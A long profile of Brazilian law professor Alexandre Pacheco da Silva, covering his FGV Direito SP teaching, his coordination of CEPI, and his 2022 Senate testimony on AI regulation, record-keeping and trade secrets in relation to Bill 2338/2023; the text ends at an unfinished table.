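# Alexandre Pacheco da Silva: Law Professor at FGV Direito SP and Coordinator of CEPI

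## Education and teaching at FGV Direito SP

Alexandre Pacheco da Silva is a Brazilian law professor who specialises in law and technology. He teaches at FGV Direito SP, the São Paulo law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private foundation for teaching and research. He coordinates the school's Center for Education and Research in Innovation (CEPI, from its Portuguese name). He appears in the Brazilian debate on AI law mainly because he testified in May 2022 before the commission of jurists that the Senate had set up to draft a text on AI. His training and most of his courses are in innovation law, which covers the contracts, property rights and company structures used to develop and sell new technology.

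### The school

Two of his three degrees come from FGV Direito SP, the school that now employs him. FGV founded the school on 1 July 2002 and opened its undergraduate law course in 2005, according to the course's official plan, the *Projeto Pedagógico do Curso de Graduação (PPC)* (2025). Before that, FGV had paid for market research in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro. The researchers interviewed large law firms, company human resources departments, auditors and headhunters without naming their client. They concluded that the market lacked lawyers who also understood economics, finance and accounting.

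That account comes from a founder that commissioned the research itself, but the curriculum supports it. In the third semester, accounting and economics take 90 class hours each, as much as property law or civil procedure. The idea also predates the school. From 1966 to 1970, FGV ran a center where jurists, including the Americans David Trubek and Henry Steiner, trained company lawyers using a new method that combined law with economics and accounting.

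The school wants its teachers to lecture less than Brazilian law professors traditionally have. It trains them in the case method, simulation and role-play, problem-based learning, legal clinics and Socratic dialogue. They must also submit their syllabuses, teaching techniques and grading methods to open criticism from their colleagues. The school says many other institutions leave each course to its professor.

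### Three degrees

Pacheco da Silva's staff profile, FGV São Paulo Law School's *Alexandre Pacheco da Silva*, lists a law degree and then a master's in Law and Development from FGV Direito SP, followed by a doctorate in Scientific and Technological Policy from the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), a public university in the state of São Paulo. The profile does not give the title, date or supervisor of his master's dissertation or doctoral thesis.

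The undergraduate course at FGV Direito SP runs for ten semesters and took its first students in 2005, so hardly anyone can have graduated before the end of 2009. Pacheco da Silva was teaching at the school by 2012. If he had his law degree by then, he was among its earliest graduates.

His master's was in law and development, the study of how legal rules and institutions help or hold back a country's economic and social development. A scholar in the field might ask whether slow courts discourage investment, or whether strict patent rules help or hurt a country that imports most of its technology. The subject is close to FGV's stated mission of stimulating national development. FGV Direito SP's undergraduate curriculum includes a 90-hour course called Law and Development in the tenth and last semester.

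He did his doctorate outside a law faculty, in scientific and technological policy. The field studies how a society produces knowledge and technology, who gains from them, and what governments, universities and companies can do to steer the process. Unicamp's *Graduate Programme in Science and Technology Policy (PPG-PCT)* lists the questions its researchers work on. Some are about the state, such as how to judge whether a policy suits its goals, or which public instruments best encourage private companies to invest in research. Others are about universities and companies, such as whether ties between them can really change the conditions for innovation, and how multinational companies affect a country's capacity to develop its own technology.

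Researchers have approached these questions through economics, management, sociology, political science, history, anthropology and philosophy, and the program tries to combine these approaches. Unicamp does not name law among the disciplines, but the program aims to train professionals from different areas, including lawyers. Its founding principle is that science and technology evolve through a social process shaped by political and economic forces. Studying this is useful for someone who goes on to advise on regulation, because it directs attention to how a rule affects the people who build and use a technology, which a purely legal training can leave to others.

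His doctorate is from Unicamp's Geosciences Institute because the institute houses the Department of Science and Technology Policy, where he studied. The institute runs four graduate programs: geosciences, geography, the teaching and history of earth sciences, and science and technology policy.

### Post and programs

He has been a professor at FGV São Paulo Law School since 2012, and the school lists him as permanent, full-time faculty. Full-time faculty also do research and other work connected with teaching, and the school tries to cap their classroom hours to leave time for it.

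The profile lists him in four programs: the undergraduate degree, the professional master's, the professional doctorate and FGV LAW. FGV LAW, the school's continuing education arm, offers *lato sensu* postgraduate courses, which provide specialist training for people who already have a degree and usually a job, but do not lead to a master's or doctorate. The professional master's and doctorate are practice-oriented degrees. The school also runs an academic master's and doctorate, but his profile does not list them. His postgraduate students are therefore likely to be mostly working professionals, who bring problems from law firms and companies into class.

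### What he teaches

The profile lists seven subjects: intellectual property, digital law, data protection, entrepreneurship, startup financing, technology contracts, and entertainment contracts. Digital law and data protection deal largely with duties that the state imposes on those who use technology. Data protection in Brazil is based mainly on the LGPD (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados), the general data protection law. Most of the other subjects deal with private agreements about who owns an invention, who pays for its development, and what the parties promise one another.

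FGV Direito SP teaches digital law in the sixth semester of its undergraduate degree, with 90 class hours, the same as constitutional law. By then, students have taken contracts, property, criminal law and the first course in administrative law, so a professor can build on these subjects.

FGV Direito SP's *Pós-Graduação em Propriedade Intelectual e Direito da Inovação* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the school teaches Pacheco da Silva's deal-making subjects. It is the program of an FGV LAW course in intellectual property and innovation law that began in March 2026. The course runs for three semesters, with 432 class hours on Wednesday and Thursday evenings, and admits people with experience in the field. The program does not name the lecturers, so it is not evidence of his own classes.

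One of its compulsory courses, 32 hours long, is called Structuring Innovation Businesses, and it covers both entrepreneurship and startup financing. The syllabus follows a young company through its life:

1. The founders conceive the business and make their first, provisional agreements about who owns what.
2. The company grows, and its lawyers have to rework that structure.
3. It hires. Here students look at employment law and at vesting, an arrangement under which key staff earn the right to buy shares in the company over time, which gives them a reason to stay.
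4. It looks for help to grow faster, from incubators and accelerators or from a large company that invests in smaller ones.
5. It raises money: from the public through equity crowdfunding, from wealthy individuals (angel investors), or from seed and venture capital funds.

The fifth stage of the course covers the contracts. An angel investor in Brazil can use a participation contract, which lets the investor share in the results without becoming a partner in the company, or a convertible loan, a debt that the lender may later exchange for shares. The difference matters a lot if the company fails, because partners, lenders and outside investors face different risks. The course ends with other sources of funding for innovation, including public development agencies and foreign money.

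A separate course, also 32 hours long, covers technology contracts. Students first work out which features of a technology a contract must capture before one company can transfer it to another. They then assess the legal risks of the transaction and study disputes that have arisen from such transfers. The syllabus covers agreements for joint development, technology supply, data access, profile building, and partnerships between universities and companies. Several of these agreements overlap with his other subjects. A data access contract raises questions under the LGPD if the data concern identifiable people, and his doctoral field includes the study of partnerships between universities and companies.

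Much of the rest of the program covers intellectual property, with separate courses on copyright, trademarks and patents. The patent course includes the choice between a patent and a trade secret. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights for a limited period in exchange for describing the invention publicly. A trade secret is confidential business or technical information that the law protects from disclosure. It has no fixed term, but it loses its value if others find it out. A company that keeps the design of an AI model to itself has chosen secrecy, and a law that requires it to explain how the model works may limit that choice.

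The course on entertainment contracts covers music publishing, artists' and agents' agreements, streaming, influencer advertising, and the co-production and distribution of films. Students also learn to clear rights, which means getting permission for all protected material that appears in a production, and to structure productions based on true stories. A companion course on entertainment law covers the use of AI to create music, films and games, including who counts as the author of such work and whether the law protects it. It also covers the liability of social media platforms and the Brazilian advertising industry's self-regulation through a private council called CONAR.

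### LENT, Labtech and practical work

FGV São Paulo Law School also credits him with founding two of its laboratories, the Laboratory of New Technology Companies (LENT) and Labtech, but does not say when he founded them, what they do or how students take part. LENT's name suggests that it works with startups, which would fit his courses on entrepreneurship and startup financing.

In the fifth semester, FGV Direito SP devotes 180 class hours, double the normal load, to the Multidisciplinary Practice Project. Students choose a project from options defined by the professor, then decide its scope, methods and final product. Specialists give seminars on topics relevant to the projects, and mentors are available at certain points. The initial focus is legal and social entrepreneurship. A panel and the supervising professor grade the projects and consider how committed the students were and how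 well they managed their own learning, so a failed project need not mean a poor grade.

Legal clinics follow in the sixth and seventh semesters, at 90 hours each. Students work on real problems for nonprofit organizations and vulnerable groups, in areas from human rights and environmental law to business law and mediation. They may write legal opinions, negotiate out-of-court settlements, help bring lawsuits or prepare submissions to public bodies. Some draft legislative proposals, or track bills and court decisions for the clinic's partners.

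## Coordinating CEPI and the path to AI

CEPI, the center that Pacheco da Silva coordinates, studies how technology changes the law and the work of lawyers. FGV Direito SP's *Research Bodies* lists it as one of 14 research bodies; others cover tax, criminal law, capital markets and the Supreme Court. The school wants these bodies to improve its courses and attract students as well as publish. It also wants them to talk with companies, public authorities and civil society groups, so advising the Senate is part of their ordinary work.

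According to FGV Direito SP's *Technology impact on Law*, CEPI studies the present and future of legal work, and the school's teachers use the results to update their courses. The center also studies legal education. One project, the *Law Teaching Observatory*, began in 2013 and has since closed. Its researchers combined public statistics with case studies to describe Brazil's law schools, their teachers and students, and what the schools taught.

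### Two coordinators

Pacheco da Silva shares the post with Marina Feferbaum, who took her three law degrees at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo and works on legal education and on human rights and technology. She was coordinator by 2020, when *Formação jurídica e novas tecnologias*, an article on legal training, gave her that title in its author note, and she still held the post in March 2023. The earliest dated document that names Pacheco da Silva as coordinator is from June 2022. His staff profile at FGV São Paulo Law School gives the same title but no start date, so he may have held the post well before then.

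The credits in the center's reports are the best guide to what a coordinator does. CEPI FGV Direito SP's *Formando a advocacia do presente e do futuro* (2023), a study of the skills lawyers need, lists Pacheco da Silva and Feferbaum as general coordinators. Below them are two academic coordinators, Ana Paula Camelo and Clio Nudel Radomysler, and an executive coordinator, Alexandre Zavaglia. The six-person research team includes those three but not the general coordinators. Some projects have their own leaders, including Guilherme Klafke, a constitutional lawyer profiled in the Gunda-Werner-Institut's *Guilherme Klafke, PhD*.

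A general coordinator therefore probably oversees the research and is responsible for it without doing most of it. Listing Pacheco da Silva in this role is good evidence that he endorsed the work, but only weakly suggests that he wrote it.

### From digital currencies to startups

CEPI was formed through a merger that included GEPI, the school's innovation research group. GEPI was still using its own name in November 2015, and CEPI was publishing under the new name by 2018, so the merger happened between those dates.

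The 2015 date comes from a seminar on digital currencies that GEPI planned for 24 November. The preliminary program from FGV Direito SP (2015) lists Pacheco da Silva as moderator of the last of three panels, on the legal challenges of regulation. The panel's planned speakers were specialists in consumer, criminal and contract law and someone from Brazil's central bank. The organizers saw two main legal problems. Lawyers disagreed about whether something like Bitcoin was a currency, a security or a commodity, and the classification affects which rules apply. People could also use it to evade tax or launder money.

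GEPI wanted to turn the day's discussion into a line of research and material for its courses. It also looked for corporate sponsors, and a company that gave R$5,000 would become a co-organizer and could give a talk to the school's students. The program is evidence that Pacheco da Silva was working on the regulation of new technology by 2015, but because he was a moderator, it doesn't show what he thought about it.

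The next step was *Legal Aspects of Innovation*, a project that FGV Direito SP began in 2016 and lists as ongoing. It covers the legal problems that innovation creates for startups and established companies, with an emphasis on regulation. Its topics include intellectual property, startups' contracts and taxes, and fashion law. These overlap heavily with the courses Pacheco da Silva teaches, but the project description doesn't mention him or AI.

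CEPI's documented path to AI went through its research on the legal profession. In 2018 the center completed its first study in that line, on how computer technologies associated with AI were reorganizing legal jobs and what law schools should do about it. CEPI first treated AI as something lawyers would have to work with, and later advised on how the state should regulate it. The dates also fit a move from Bitcoin to startups and then to AI, but FGV does not describe it that way.

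### AI in legal work and education

The center's most recent AI research is about generative AI. AcademicJobs' *A Revolução da IA Generativa no Setor Jurídico Brasileiro* reports that in May 2026 CEPI launched a survey of how generative AI is used in Brazilian legal work. The article gives a sample of more than 1,800 people, but that is also the size of a separate survey that sections of the Brazilian bar association (OAB) had published in March with the research institute ITS Rio and the platform Trybe. AcademicJobs may have mixed up the two, so its percentages for CEPI can't be relied on. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that in the bar association's survey, 77% of legal professionals used generative AI frequently and 41% used it through personal accounts, without their organization's knowledge or consent.

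CEPI has also studied how people learn law with these tools. *Inteligência Artificial Generativa Na Educação Judicial* (Radomysler, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) draws on the center's research to identify the ethical, legal and teaching problems that generative AI raises in judicial education, and to collect good practices. In 2024 the center held a meeting on generative AI in universities as part of a project with FGV's Educational Innovation Hub. According to FGV's *Experts debate generative AI’s growing impact on higher education*, participants discussed whether students would come to depend on the technology and whether it would weaken their relationships with teachers. Pacheco da Silva is not an author of the 2025 article, and neither FGV nor AcademicJobs connects him by name with the other two projects, though he may have been involved in all of them as coordinator.

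His name appears more often on earlier work. With Feferbaum and Emerson Ribeiro Fabiani, he organized (roughly, edited) the 2018 publication that summarized the interview-based part of the study of legal jobs. The study examined how well prepared legal professionals were for technology-based work and how they could prepare. FGV and Google Brasil supported it, according to Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site. In 2021, the same three organized *Transformações no ensino jurídico*, a book on changes in legal education.

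*Relatório temático #2* (Camelo, Radomysler and colleagues, 2022), a short report he wrote with seven co-authors, reviews the literature on what people mean by "soft" and "hard" skills in law. The report is not about AI, but it prepared the ground for the 2023 study of lawyers' skills, the largest piece of research on which he appears as general coordinator.

For that study, a contractor telephoned 400 law firms across Brazil between September and November 2022. The researchers based each region's share of the sample on its number of registered lawyers and left out one-person practices. They also interviewed specialists in new legal tools, legal training and the regulation of the profession. They wanted to know which technologies firms used, what new kinds of work had appeared, and which skills lawyers now needed.

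CEPI FGV Direito SP found that 87% of firms had tools for tracking court cases and 81% had tools for legal research. AI was most common in the biggest firms. Of those with more than 100 lawyers, 48% used AI tools for analysis, compared with 18% of those with 41 to 100. The researchers suggested cost as a reason, and smaller firms in particular said that legal technology was very expensive. The overall margin of error is five percentage points, but it is wider for subgroups such as the largest firms, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

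Technology also ranked low among the skills that firms considered essential. Legal skills came first with 39%, followed by management (26%), social and emotional skills (20%) and technological skills (15%). But when interviewers asked an open-ended question about what made a lawyer stand out, knowledge of technology came second at 19%, behind legal knowledge at 41%. Firms seem to have seen knowledge of technology as an advantage more than a requirement.

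CEPI's figures are now best read as describing the profession just before generative AI arrived. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, as the fieldwork finished, and by March 2026 most respondents to the bar association's survey were using generative AI frequently. The two surveys are not directly comparable, since one counted firms and the other individuals.

### Advice to the Senate

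The strongest documentary link between CEPI under his coordination and AI regulation is *Contribuição Conjunta à Comissão de Juristas*, a paper that CEPI wrote with IP.rec, a nonprofit law and technology research institute in Recife. CEPI sent it to the Senate's commission of jurists on 10 June 2022, four weeks after he testified there. The credits list Pacheco da Silva and Feferbaum as coordinators and eight other people on CEPI's team. No single proposal can be attributed to him, but the center is very unlikely to have sent the commission a paper with his name on it if he disagreed with its main points.

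Much of the paper is a critique of Bill 21-A/2020, one of the three pending bills that the commission had to replace. The two organizations thought its definition of AI could not cover the variety of uses and that the bill relied too much on general principles. They warned against passing a law just to have one, and argued that an AI law should settle questions that existing laws leave open. They also objected to the bill's emphasis on benefits. In their view, whoever uses an AI system should be able to prove that it brings the claimed benefits, and speed or efficiency should not justify using it indefinitely.

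They wanted the rules to vary with the risk and the sector. They argued that the use of facial recognition by police and criminal courts should count as at least high risk, because it had repeatedly led to wrongful arrests and convictions, especially of Black people. They noted that such failures had led others to question or ban the technology, but did not ask for a ban themselves. They also argued that in high-risk uses, such as health care, the human operator must be able to intervene in the system's decision.

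The paper is most specific about what organizations would have to do:

- Document the measures they take to reduce risk at every stage of a system's life, and keep the records for a fixed period, for example at least two years.
- Assess a system's impact before, during and after its use, including its social, environmental and health effects.
- Set up an ethics committee if their main business is developing AI, or if they use AI for decisions that significantly affect people. Its members should be culturally, ethnically and socially diverse, and some may come from outside.

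The ethics committee would probably be the hardest of these duties for a small company. The paper contains no exemption by size, so even a startup with five employees would need a committee if it develops AI. The paper also includes no cost estimates for any of the duties, although the center had been studying startups for years.

The two organizations accepted that trade secrets can give a company an important competitive advantage, but said that secrecy must not justify a lack of transparency or accountability, particularly when a system performs functions that matter to the public. They also did not want unlimited disclosure. They wanted information to be precise and useful to its recipients, which requires first deciding who the recipients are and what they will do with it. The paper does not explain how a company could describe a system to an outsider without giving away its design.

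They also rejected fault-based liability for AI, under which a person who suffers harm has to show that someone acted negligently or intentionally. They considered it unsuitable for the technology under any circumstances. Brazil's 2021 startup law allows regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under temporary, relaxed rules. The paper suggests that test versions developed there might not be subject to the strict liability of consumer law, which does not depend on fault. It therefore connects the center's interests in startups and AI, though it does not mention Legal Aspects of Innovation.

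The organizations did not insist on a new body to enforce the law. One option was to turn the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, into a full regulatory agency with a specialized AI department. They wanted any regulator to have secure funding, make its decisions independently, and include different sectors of society in its work.

### Ethics committees in practice

CEPI then developed a framework for creating the kind of committee it had recommended, an ethics committee to evaluate AI projects. It presented the framework in March 2023 at a two-day event with speakers from Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the company that owns the São Paulo stock exchange. The event program, FGV's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence in companies*, lists Feferbaum, Klafke and Zavaglia as presenters of the research and does not include Pacheco da Silva.

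He did coordinate a related book from the same year, a collection of essays on ethics, governance and AI, with Feferbaum, Zavaglia and Ana Carolina Rodrigues Dias Silveira, a CEPI researcher who had also worked on the paper for the Senate. According to a summary by Grupo Treinar, a training company, the contributors include academics, jurists and other professionals, who write about the ethical implications of AI, responsible governance and the difficulties of regulation. As with the center's reports, coordinating the collection is evidence of his interest in the subject, but the arguments are those of the individual contributors.

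## Testimony to the Senate's commission of jurists in May 2022

Pacheco da Silva gave the commission of jurists his own views at a public hearing four weeks before CEPI sent it its paper. The testimony is better evidence of what he thinks than the paper, because he spoke for himself and the Senate published a full transcript. It is also narrower, as he spent most of his time on how a law can make developers account for their AI systems without making them reveal their trade secrets.

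### The commission

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission on 17 February 2022. *Senado Federal instala comissão de juristas para elaborar o projeto de regulação* (Palhares, 2022) lists Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, as chair and Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur. The 18 members had to draft a substitute for Bills 5.051/2019, 21/2020 and 872/2021. They had 120 days from their first meeting on 30 March, but did not deliver the draft until December.

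At that first meeting, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva said the commission faced a hard choice about how much of the law should consist of principles. Ana Frazão, another member, expected her colleagues to agree on principles and aims but disagree about how to achieve them. Pacheco da Silva's testimony was largely an answer to that question.

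The commission held hearings on four days in April and May. When Mendes presented the results on 1 December, she said it had heard more than 50 experts and received more than 100 written contributions, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that the commission's draft became the basis of Bill 2338/2023.

### Panel 8

Pacheco da Silva spoke by video on 12 May, in the second of the day's three panels. Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) contains the minutes and the transcript. The panel covered the "sociotechnical" design of trustworthy AI, including security, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. Juliano Maranhão, the commission member who moderated it, explained that sociotechnical measures cover the people and organizations around a system as well as its software. He asked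 which measures reduce risk, and how a law could get developers and users to commit to them.

The other speakers were Diogo Cortiz, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo; Fernanda Viégas, a Google researcher and Harvard computer science professor; Rodolfo Avelino, a cybersecurity specialist at the São Paulo college Insper; and Nina da Hora, a computer scientist who studies facial biometrics. Cordeiro's interview with Avelino for Insper, *Por que é importante regular a inteligência artificial no Brasil*, mistakenly names Marina Feferbaum as the panelist from FGV. The minutes list Pacheco da Silva, and the transcript contains his speech and replies.

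### Transparency about data and about decisions

He began with the two main parts of an AI system, the data and the model. The data are the raw material. The model is a mathematical structure that finds correlations in the data and draws inferences, which lead to decisions that affect people. A developer can therefore be open about the data, about how the model reaches its decisions, or both.

He thought transparency about data had advanced considerably but was still far from ideal, and that companies had not resisted it much. He gave no evidence for this, and Viégas had just told the panel that developers pass datasets and models from one project to the next with almost no documentation of their contents, biases or limits. Companies may have been willing in principle to disclose their data but had little documentation to share.

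He considered the model the harder problem, because researchers were still testing ways to explain how models produce their results, and in some cases no adequate tools existed. Trade secrets add a legal obstacle. He accepted that the protection is fair, given how much developers invest, but it also hinders people who believe a system has treated them unjustly and want to know why.

To show the harm unfair systems can do, he cited a 2020 study of fairness checklists by Madaio, Stark, Vaughan and Wallach. He listed lost opportunities, unequal distribution of resources, reinforcement of negative stereotypes, damage to people's self-esteem from offensive content, and underrepresentation of some groups. He wanted the new law to settle how Brazil could encourage developers to look for such biases while protecting their secrets.

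### Why he thought principles were not enough

He argued that a bill made up mainly of principles could not do this, because principles are too abstract and general to get developers to invest in detecting bias as quickly as society expects. A large company may invest anyway to protect its reputation, but a new company has several reasons to put the work off and spend the money on improving its product.

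Here and again later, the transcript reads "custos habitacionais" (housing costs), which makes no sense in context. He almost certainly said "custos reputacionais" (reputational costs). His argument is that these costs restrain only companies with a reputation to lose, so the law has to reach the others.

This is a plausible account of how companies behave, but he offered no data on how much either group spends on detecting bias. If small companies neglect bias because they are short of money, the compulsory paperwork he proposed will burden them most. He mentioned that developers differ in size but did not propose lighter duties for small ones, and neither did the paper that CEPI sent in June.

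Pacheco da Silva called principles fundamental, but said a bill also had to require documentation of AI systems, give companies incentives to oversee themselves, and create an authority to set risk levels.

### A public authority

The authority would set the criteria for assessing risk and define several risk levels. One level, unacceptable risk, would cover systems that are not ready to enter the market. He did not name any such system. He first said that the authority need not be public, though a public one would have several advantages. By the end of the session, he called a public authority fundamental.

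He again cited reputation in rejecting exclusive self-regulation, arguing that reputational pressure is too uneven across the market to produce large voluntary investments. He still saw a role for private initiative. He praised AI Fairness 360, a set of tools for finding and reducing bias, as well as standards work at Oxford and the Singapore government's model for AI governance. Companies could keep developing such methods, and the authority would validate the ones that worked and make the results comparable.

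The commission's witnesses disagreed about who should regulate AI. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, records Pacheco da Silva's proposal for an authority alongside those of Ivar Hartmann, who wanted a dedicated AI agency, and Paloma Mendes, who wanted an independent regulator drawn from different sectors and disciplines. Fernando Filgueiras doubted that one regulator could cover everything and preferred to coordinate existing bodies. Virgílio Almeida warned that a new agency would struggle to find qualified staff because companies were competing for the same people. This is a serious problem for Pacheco da Silva's plan, because the authority would need staff who could judge technical records.

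Raquel Lima Saraiva also opposed a new authority. She helped coordinate IP.rec's side of the joint paper in June. The decision by IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP not to insist on a new body may be a compromise between her position and his.

### Compulsory records

His testimony centered on the duty to keep records. He wanted developers and users of AI to produce internal reports with restricted circulation. These would describe the models the developers used, how they trained and tested them, how well the system performed, and what happened when users tried it. The reports would also describe the data's source, how well the data represent the population, and how vulnerable groups are treated in them.

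The records would help courts and authorities examine a disputed decision afterwards. He pointed out that a person may see a decision as unjust, but the legal question is whether it was lawful, which takes evidence to answer. The records would also show what the developer had done to prevent unfair results, such as running tests, improving the data or using techniques to reduce bias.

He wanted the bill to say that such efforts could reduce a developer's liability, which would give companies a financial reason to do the work as well as document it. According to Senado Federal, Nelson Rosenvald similarly argued at the hearings that judges should distinguish a careful company from one that does nothing, so that the law rewards precaution.

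The idea is in tension with the joint paper, which rejected fault-based liability for AI under any circumstances. If liability does not depend on fault, a developer who took every precaution must still compensate the victim. The developer's records might reduce a fine, or perhaps the damages, but would not remove its liability. Pacheco da Silva did not say which kind of reduction he meant, so the two positions may be compatible.

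### Internal committees

His remaining proposal was to encourage companies to set up ethics committees or similar bodies. These bodies would help choose measures against bias, write internal policies, promote diversity in the teams that build and use AI, and check the quality of the records. He compared them with research ethics committees in health care and with the hospital commissions that review patients' records when something may have gone wrong.

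At the hearing, he spoke of incentives. The joint paper went further and proposed making such committees compulsory for many organizations. He may have changed his mind, or his co-authors may have wanted a stronger rule.

### Two ways to protect a secret

Pacheco da Silva described two options for what a company required to keep records would share with the authority. The company could give the authority everything about the system's architecture and data, and the authority would promise to keep it confidential. Or the company could give only a general description of how the system works, together with much more detailed records of what it had done to prevent harm. He preferred the second option.

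A credit-scoring model can illustrate the difference, though he did not use this example. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, had raised the problem of credit earlier that morning. She said that a traditional lender refuses someone because of something that person did, whereas an algorithm uses correlations to put people into groups. There may be no fact in the applicant's own life that explains the refusal.

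Suppose a small lender trains a model on its past loans, using each borrower's income, payment history and postcode. The model rejects a woman who has always paid her bills. She suspects that her postcode counted against her, and that postcodes in her city closely correlate with race. The lender is willing to tell her which kinds of data it used, which is transparency about data. It refuses to tell her how much weight the model gives each kind, because it considers that a trade secret.

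With full disclosure, the lender would give the authority its model and a complete account of the training data. The authority could rerun the woman's application with a different postcode and see whether the answer changed. But it would then hold copies of every lender's most valuable asset. If someone leaked the files, competitors could copy the models, and penalizing the leak would not make them secret again. He rejected this option because, he said, a promise of confidentiality would not be enough to prevent the damage from a leak.

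Under his preferred approach, the authority would receive a short description of a model that estimates the chance of repayment from three kinds of data. The records of the lender's precautions would be much longer. They might show that the lender compared approval rates for Black and white applicants with similar payment histories, found a gap, removed the postcode, and repeated the test. The authority would also be able to tell if the lender had never run such a test.

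The authority would then know whether the lender had been careful, but it might still not know why the model rejected this woman. Pacheco da Silva partly allowed for this by saying that some information about the system could help explain an unwanted decision, but he did not say how much of it the authority should get. The authority would also depend on the lender's own account of its tests, and a lender could choose a test it knew it would pass.

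His argument about leaks is stronger against storing complete models at the authority than against letting inspectors examine them. Inspectors could test the credit model on the lender's own computers and leave without a copy, which would give them most of the benefit of full disclosure with less of the risk. He did not discuss this possibility. Detailed records also carry some risk, because a competitor could learn something about the model even from a note that the lender removed postcodes.

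### What the other panelists thought

Viégas partly supported him on limited disclosure. She said that if total transparency worked, the experts who build these systems would already understand everything about them. Her best example was Google's flight search. Its model predicted fares accurately, but nobody trusted it. When the team told people only that it was a good day to buy, they took it for a sales pitch. When the team told them that the fare had a 75% chance of rising by US$17 within five days, they found the numbers confusing and stressful. They began to trust the tool only when the team showed them the usual range of fares for the route, where that day's fare fell within it, and how fares had changed.

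The flight example is about ordinary users, though, and Pacheco da Silva's records were for an authority, which could employ people able to read technical material. He and Viégas both believed in documentation. Viégas said regulation could help a lot by requiring it, and pointed to Google's Model Cards, short documents that set out a model's origin, uses and limits. Pacheco da Silva told the panel that he was building on this part of her talk.

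Da Hora also supported model cards but did not think they were enough, because people outside the field would not understand them. Someone who reads that facial recognition is safer than a password, and then finds that the app does not recognize her face, needs an explanation she can use, and a technical file does not give her one. This is a gap in Pacheco da Silva's proposal. In the credit example, the authority would learn a good deal about the lender's model, but the woman who lost the loan might learn nothing new. The joint paper came closer to da Hora's position, since it called for information suited to the people receiving it.

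She also pointed out that people use AI in ways its developers did not plan. Voice assistants were first used to read people their schedules and later to help people with disabilities. Records from the development stage cannot cover uses that nobody expected, so a company would have to keep updating those records after release.

Cortiz objected to general rules. He considers AI a field of knowledge rather than a single technology, and thinks regulation should start from particular uses. A system that helps decide migration cases carries far more risk than one that balances the teams in a football video game. Methods also differ, so a test for bias that works on images may not work on text. In the closing discussion, he said a general law would have to stay broad, much like the existing statements of principles, because specific rules could make some uses of the technology impossible.

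A duty to keep records can answer much of this objection. It can require a company to report how it tested for bias but let the company choose the test, so the same rule can apply to an image system and a translation system. However, their results will be harder to compare, and comparability was one of the main things Pacheco da Silva wanted from the authority.

Avelino expected small and medium-sized companies to rent AI from a few large foreign providers, as they already did with cloud computing. A startup that rents a model cannot document how someone else trained it. Pacheco da Silva referred to a complex chain of developers and users, but did not say which of them should keep which records.

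### His replies to Maranhão

Maranhão asked him two questions. One was about article 20 of the LGPD, which lets people request a review of decisions a computer made about them without human involvement. Its first paragraph requires organizations to explain the criteria they used, but makes an exception for trade secrets. Maranhão asked whether an AI law should do more than set the interest in an explanation against the interest in trade secrecy.

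The paragraph does not cover whether a company tested its system or did anything to reduce bias, and Pacheco da Silva thought that it should. Without that information, he said, nobody can judge how hard the company tried to avoid a bad result. The gap also weakens the article's second paragraph, under which the ANPD, the data protection authority, can audit a company that relies on secrecy. If the law does not tell companies what to record, auditors will find different material at each one, and sometimes nothing useful. He concluded that the rule would be hard to apply.

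In the credit example, the woman asks for an explanation, the lender cites its trade secret, and the ANPD sends auditors. They can ask how the lender checked for racial bias, but if it never checked, they have nothing to examine. Compulsory records would give them evidence that they could compare with what other lenders had done. This is the best argument for his proposal, because the records would fix a procedure Brazilian law already has. An audit would also provide some of the outside checking that his preferred form of disclosure otherwise lacks.

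Maranhão also asked whether a law could classify risks in general, by type of application, or whether medicine, telecommunications and education each needed their own classification. Pacheco da Silva answered a slightly different question, saying that a general framework should tell every company what information to collect, when and in what form, so that people could see which good practices work everywhere and which suit only one sector. Individual sectors could then add their own requirements under a public authority. He did not say who should decide which uses are high-risk.

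Most speakers at the hearings favored sectoral regulation, according to Senado Federal, though some also wanted central coordination to keep the sectors' rules from conflicting. Pacheco da Silva's answer on records, with a common core and sectoral additions, is close to that position.

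## His proposals and Bill 2338/2023

The commission delivered its final report and a draft law on 6 December 2022, almost seven months after Pacheco da Silva testified. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, a different person from the professor, introduced the draft in 2023 as Bill 2338/2023. The bill shares much with the testimony, including risk levels, compulsory records and a public authority, but this is not evidence that the professor influenced it. Senator Pacheco (2023) wrote in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* that the commission had drawn on the hearings, written submissions and a study of AI regulation in more than 30 OECD countries. He did not credit any provision to a particular witness.

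### From the Senate to the Chamber

A temporary Senate committee examined the bill along with seven other AI bills. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, wrote a substitute text to replace the bill's entire wording and revised it several times between June and December 2024. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the committee approved the substitute on 5 December and the full Senate approved it on 10 December, with four senators voting against. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

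In *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes explains the 3 December version of the bill, which appears to be very close to the one the Senate approved. Two days later he accepted one more amendment, which reserves the regulation of online content for a separate law. The full Senate then adjusted the wording of article 44 and accepted no further amendments.

The bill has stalled in the Chamber. On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Any change the deputies make has to go back to the senators, so an early agreement would save time. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still writing the report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*.

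By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described his campaign. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to report a vote.

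The table shows where the bill deals with Pacheco da Silva's main proposals. The last column compares them with the 2023 text.

| Point | 2023 text | Gomes's substitute | 2023 text compared with his proposal |
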